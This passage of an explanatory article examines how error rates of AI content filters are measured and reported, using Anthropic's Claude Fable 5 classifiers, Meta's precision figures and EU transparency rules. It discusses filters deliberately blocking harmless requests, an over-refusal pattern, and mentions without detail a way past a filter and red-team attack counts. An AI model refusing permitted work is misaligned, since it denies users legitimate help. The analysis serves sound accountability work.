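| Overturn rate | Anthropic reversed 10.6% of appealed bans (January–June 2026) | Bans that nobody appealed |
| Error on a test set | An Anthropic filter blocked 26% of graduate-level chemistry questions (2025) | How closely the questions resemble real requests |
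| Error in a random sample | About 9% of Facebook removals were wrong (June 2026) | Harmful posts that stayed up |

### How often Claude Fable 5's filters fire

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with filters for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities. It warned that the filters would catch some harmless requests, but said they were triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. So less than 5% of sessions included a wrongful block, but the share of blocks that were wrongful could be anything from 0% to 100%.

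The figure is also a share of sessions, not requests, so it can't be compared directly with the 0.05% of requests that Anthropic's weapons filter flagged in shadow mode. If a typical session had 20 requests and the filter fired on only one request in each flagged session, 5% of sessions would be 0.25% of requests. Biologists also couldn't learn much from the average, because Anthropic had set Fable 5 to hand most biology and chemistry requests to a weaker model.

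In August, Anthropic announced an update that cut these switches, which it calls fallbacks, by about 85% for biology in its own tests. It had rewritten the classifier's rules to allow more harmless uses, then retrained it. This isn't an error rate either. Suppose the old filter switched 1,000 biology requests, 100 of them rightly. Two very different updates would both cut the total to 150:

| | Rightly switched | Wrongly switched | Wrongful share | Harms newly missed |
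|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Before the update | 100 | 900 | 90% | |
| The new filter recognises harmless requests | 100 | 50 | 33% | 0 |
| The new filter ignores 85% of requests at random | 15 | 135 | 90% | 85 |

The real update was probably much closer to the first case. Fable 5 had launched with almost all biology questions blocked, and Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally flagged harmful research and dual-use research, which could help either medicine or weapons. But it didn't publish a number for that check. In live use, the number of fallbacks can also drop because biologists give up and go elsewhere.

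An earlier change to the cybersecurity filter probably increased wrongful blocks. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 on 12 June, when the US government imposed export controls after Amazon researchers found a way past the filter. Before restoring the model on 1 July, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the researchers' technique in over 99% of cases. It said the new classifier also flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often, but did not say by how much.

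### A margin that blocks harmless requests on purpose

Anthropic sets these classifiers to fire on some requests that it knows are probably harmless, and calls this a safety margin. A request has to look clearly safe to get through. The margin makes harmful requests less likely to get through, and someone who finds a small gap in the filter may reach only low-risk material. Anthropic made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any previous model.

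In a later post about the cybersecurity filter, Anthropic explained which requests the margin affects. It expects to allow many low-risk requests, such as scanning publicly accessible systems, but still blocks a large fraction of them. It doesn't intend to block plainly benign work such as debugging, and says any such blocks are likely false positives caused by the margin.

Anthropic defines false positives inconsistently. In its August post, they include very low-risk requests that fall within the margin. For the later Fable 5.1, it defined them as uses the classifier is not intended to block, which could exclude anything the classifier blocks on purpose. Anthropic reported fewer false positives for Fable 5.1 than at Fable 5's launch, while keeping a wide margin.

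The choice of definition can even decide whether a filter seems to improve. In this invented example, a company narrows its margin and changes nothing else:

| | Wide margin | Narrow margin |
|---|---:|---:|
| Risky requests blocked | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Low-risk requests blocked on purpose | 5,000 | 500 |
| Harmless requests blocked by accident | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Wrongful share if deliberate blocks count as errors | 70% | 45% |
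| Wrongful share if they count as correct | 20% | 36% |

Under the second definition, the filter appears to get worse after the company stops blocking 4,500 low-risk requests. The accidental blocks haven't increased, but they are now a larger share of a smaller total.

Auditors can't always determine whether a block was wrongful by checking it against the written policy, because a company may have two written policies. One covers what users may do, and the other covers what the classifier should block. If the first allows a low-risk request and the second requires blocking it, the auditors' answer will depend on which policy they use. A company could avoid this ambiguity by publishing the share of blocks that were wrongful under each policy.

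### How the choice of test questions changes the error rate

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025), which introduced Anthropic's current type of filter, shows how much an error rate depends on the test. The researchers built a filter to stop Claude 3.5 Sonnet from helping with chemical weapons and tried it on four sets of mostly harmless material.

| Material | Blocked |
|---|---:|
| 5,000 random conversations from Claude.ai | 0.38% |
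| General chemistry questions from a standard test | 1.5% |
| 1,000 users' chatbot conversations about chemistry | 3.4% |
| Graduate-level chemistry questions | 26% |

The two figures for conversations count only blocks beyond the model's own refusals. Even so, the same filter's highest rate in the table is almost 70 times its lowest. A company that combined the two sets of exam questions could report a rate of about 4% if a tenth were graduate-level, or 14% if half were. Sharma and colleagues think the filter performs poorly on advanced chemistry because its understanding of the subject is too limited, and found that larger classifiers generally did better.

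The 0.38% figure reflects ordinary use most closely, but it represents only about 19 conversations. Sharma and colleagues treated the extra refusals as false positives. This assumption makes little difference to the false positive rate, since nearly all conversations are harmless, but the share of blocks that were wrong depends entirely on how many of those 19 conversations deserved one.

The paper's best-known safety result also comes from a different filter than the 0.38% rate, so the two can't be combined to describe one system. People spent thousands of hours attacking a prototype that refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic. The version with the 0.38% rate had narrower rules, and Sharma and colleagues tested it with automated attacks instead. When they applied the improved methods to the prototype's broader rules, the false positive rate was about 1.74%.

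Cunningham and colleagues describe a fall in false positives for the successor, but their 0.05% figure for live traffic is the share of requests flagged in shadow mode, and they don't report any review of those requests. The system's first stage sends about 5.5% of traffic to a second stage, which flags fewer than one in 100 of those requests. A company could therefore truthfully say that its filter picks out 5.5% or 0.05% of traffic, depending on the stage.

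Cunningham and colleagues adjusted several of their designs to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot use, before comparing them. If a company quoted this 0.1% as a result, it would only be reporting a setting it had chosen.

In tests by Cunningham and colleagues, paid attackers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts on the final system, compared with 13 in 695,000 on the older design. The rate per attempt fell by almost three-quarters, but chance could easily explain the difference because the attackers found only one weakness in the final system.

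### What outside testers found

Outsiders can test Fable 5's filters by sending questions and recording when it refuses or a weaker model answers instead. *The Batch*'s article *Claude's Benchmark Problems* collects results from several organisations that did this. Artificial Analysis, which compares AI models, found that the weaker model answered about 8% of its tasks. Evaluators using Agents' Last Exam, a test of long computer tasks, reported that Fable 5 refused about 35% of them. Vals AI, another testing company, reported refusals on nearly all of its biology and cybersecurity questions.

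Vals AI also scored Fable 5 in two ways on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. It got 93.18% when the weaker model answered the blocked questions and 55.56% when every block counted as a failure. The difference comes from blocked questions that the weaker model answered correctly, so the filter blocked at least 37.6% of the questions. It blocked at most 44.4%, the share that counted as failures under the stricter scoring.

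These are exam questions, so almost all the blocks were probably unnecessary. Many were also deliberate, given how widely Anthropic had blocked biology and chemistry at launch. On Vals AI's overall index, the same change in scoring lowered Fable 5's result only from 75.14% to 74.92%. A customer who looked at the overall score could easily miss how often the filter blocked science questions.

Outside results can also go out of date quickly. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that asking Fable 5 "What is protein?" the day after the launch led to the weaker model, but the same question got a normal answer a day later. One such example proves that a mistake happened but not how common it was.

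Outside testers may also have to share private material. Anthropic keeps all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a test of abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified evaluation because this retention would have exposed its secret questions. But Anthropic could use the retained traffic for a random audit, and it says it will use the data partly to find and reduce false positives.

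Outsiders with special access have mostly looked for harm that the filters miss. One of Anthropic's partners sent Fable 5 harmful cybersecurity requests, with and without 30 publicly known tricks for getting past filters, and the model complied with none of them. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new cybersecurity filters and agreed, according to Anthropic, that they were extraordinarily strong. In June, Anthropic promised selected government partners wider early access to its models and filters for testing. Its description of this access doesn't mention measuring wrongful blocks, and testers would need a sample of users' requests to measure them in real use.

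### Meta's figures from random samples

Meta does publish an error figure based on sampling. According to Meta's *Precision* (2025), people label samples of the content that Facebook and Instagram have acted on, and the company estimates what share really broke the rules. Two people may review the same item, with a third to settle disagreements. (The page's own example gets this backwards, saying that precision of 98% to 99% means that 9,800 to 9,900 of every 10,000 items were *incorrectly* identified.)

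The page says Meta will give a 95% range, but the company's summary for the first half of 2026 gives only "around 91%" for Facebook and "around 92%" for Instagram. Without the sample sizes, readers can't tell whether the difference is real or due to sampling error. If each figure came from a simple random sample of 1,000 items, its margin of error would be almost two percentage points.

Meta had reported Instagram's precision as more than 87% in late 2025. Its filters may have improved since then, but Meta was also still extending the measure, which covered most but not all enforcement actions. Changes in labelling can also affect such figures. Meta attributed much of a 2025 rise in measured nudity and violence to better reviewer training and new review procedures, which changed how people labelled the samples.

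An average can also hide a serious failure. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) says false positives more than doubled for "a very brief period" in late 2025 because of a bug. If they had doubled for three days, the quarter's total number of false positives would have risen by only about 3%. Similarly, if a filter made 2% of all removals and half of its removals were wrong, it would add one percentage point to the overall share of removals that were wrong. Meta's figure combines mistakes by its automated systems and its human reviewers, so it isn't the error rate of any particular filter.

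### What EU law requires

Article 15 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires companies to report "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated moderation. The largest platforms must break the accuracy indicators down by official EU language. The 2024 reporting template requires companies to explain how they calculated their figures. Agarwal and colleagues welcome this rule because readers should be able to tell whether a figure came from a sample or from complaints.

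But they point out that neither the act nor the template defines accuracy. The filter in the running example could have any of these "accuracy" figures:

- 99.3%, the share of all requests that it handled correctly
- 97%, the share of blocks that nobody overturned
- 40%, the share of blocks that were correct.

Agarwal and colleagues note in *From Reports to Reality* (2025) that companies have used labels as different as "automation overturn rate", "specific accuracy" and "error rate". The paper tests whether Instagram's disclosures agree with one another and over time. Outsiders can run this test without private data, but a contradiction reveals only a fault in the reporting, not how many posts Instagram wrongly removed. Consistent reports could also share the same mistake. HIIG, a Berlin internet research institute, published an analysis of seven large platforms' 2024 reports, which argues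 that the new reporting template will fix only some of their faults and may create new ones.

The rules also don't fit AI assistants well. In the overview of its report for May to December 2025, Anthropic covers only the parts of Claude.ai that fall under the act, and notes that the template doesn't always suit such a service. It describes its classifiers there but gives no accuracy or error figure, and refers readers to a separate file for the data. Because the act doesn't cover the rest of Claude.ai, even a complete template need not include the filters on an ordinary conversation about biology.

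OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* covers automated moderation in two sentences. It mentions human oversight and safeguards against mistakes but gives no accuracy figure, and it leaves the data to separate files. In August 2026, the EU placed ChatGPT among the very large services with extra duties, such as assessing risks to users' health and fundamental rights. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces extra obligations under DSA*, OpenAI had four months to comply, and the European Commission gained powers to investigate how the service works. The Commission could use those powers to ask for evidence that ordinary users never see.

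Independent dispute bodies provide another outside check on platforms. In the first half of 2025, they handled more than 1,800 disputes and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed, according to European Commission figures cited by Agarwal and colleagues. Like other overturn rates, this isn't a general error rate.

### How a company can improve its figures without improving its filter

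If a company defines accuracy as the share of blocks that nobody overturned, it can raise the figure by granting fewer appeals or by making it harder to appeal. In every row of this table, the filter makes the same 10,000 blocks, and 60% of them are wrongful.

| | Appeals granted | Appeals rejected | Overturn rate | Blocks not overturned |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original appeals process | 300 | 40 | 88% | 97% |
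| Reviewers reject half of the valid appeals | 150 | 190 | 44% | 98.5% |
| A longer form halves all appeals | 150 | 20 | 88% | 98.5% |
| A prominent one-click appeal | 1,200 | 400 | 75% | 88% |

The company that treats its users best has the worst "accuracy" because its one-click appeal corrects four times as many mistakes. A public ranking based on this figure would reward companies for making appeals harder.

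Users can't appeal a filter's action if they don't know it happened. Anthropic originally planned to weaken some of Fable 5's answers without telling users, and outside testers couldn't have reliably counted those interventions. Anthropic dropped the plan within days, after a public outcry.

Agarwal and colleagues warn that companies control almost everything that determines whether their published reports reveal a problem, including the size of the audit, which decisions they group together and how strictly they judge appeals. They want someone outside the company to make these choices in advance, and they want companies to explain any fall in successful appeals or confirmed reports, because a fall alone isn't evidence of improvement.

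### A checklist for reports that outsiders can test

Agarwal and colleagues propose that a report should contain eight things:

1. The exact group of decisions covered, such as one filter's removals under one policy in one language and month, with later reversals counted in the month of the original decision.
2. The number of decisions in the group, and how many of them people could appeal.
3. The number reversed on appeal and the number of confirmed misses, without duplicates.
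4. An error target, the date the company set it, confirmation that it didn't depend on the appeal results, and whether it applies to this group or is only a long-term aim.
5. The source of every accuracy figure: a sample, complaints or the company's own assertion.
6. How many of the reversals and confirmed misses might not have been real mistakes, and how many would have to be false to change the conclusion.
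7. A rule, set in advance, for deciding whether the data could have revealed a missed target, and how this group fares under it.
8. The result, which is either a missed target, no contradiction found or too little information to tell.

They think companies already have, or nearly have, what the first three items and the fifth require. The main addition would be the target. Anthropic's ban figures would fall well short, because they combine bans for different reasons, don't show how many people could appeal and have no target to compare them with. Meta says its precision figure comes from sampling, which satisfies the fifth item, but it gives a single average for each platform rather than figures for the narrow groups in the first item.

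Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge several drawbacks. A company that could be embarrassed by missing a target has a reason to choose one it can't miss. They suggest requiring the company to publish the target it uses internally and explain any change, but outsiders would need access to internal documents to confirm that the published and internal targets matched. A company might also redefine the group instead of improving the filter, for example by moving a difficult kind of post into another category. The group's definition would therefore have to be fixed along with the target.

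Separate targets for every policy, country, language and product could take more work to report than to measure. Agarwal and colleagues would require targets only for groups with enough decisions to make the test useful, and would have companies publish the share of groups that have one. This saves work, but small languages and new products, where companies often know least about their errors, would get the least scrutiny. Agarwal and colleagues also oppose making every company use the same method, because every company would then repeat any mistake in it.

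A company could complete the checklist without doing a random audit, since the fifth item only requires it to say where its figures came from. The operator in the running example could do so and still correctly report "no contradiction found" against a 5% target.
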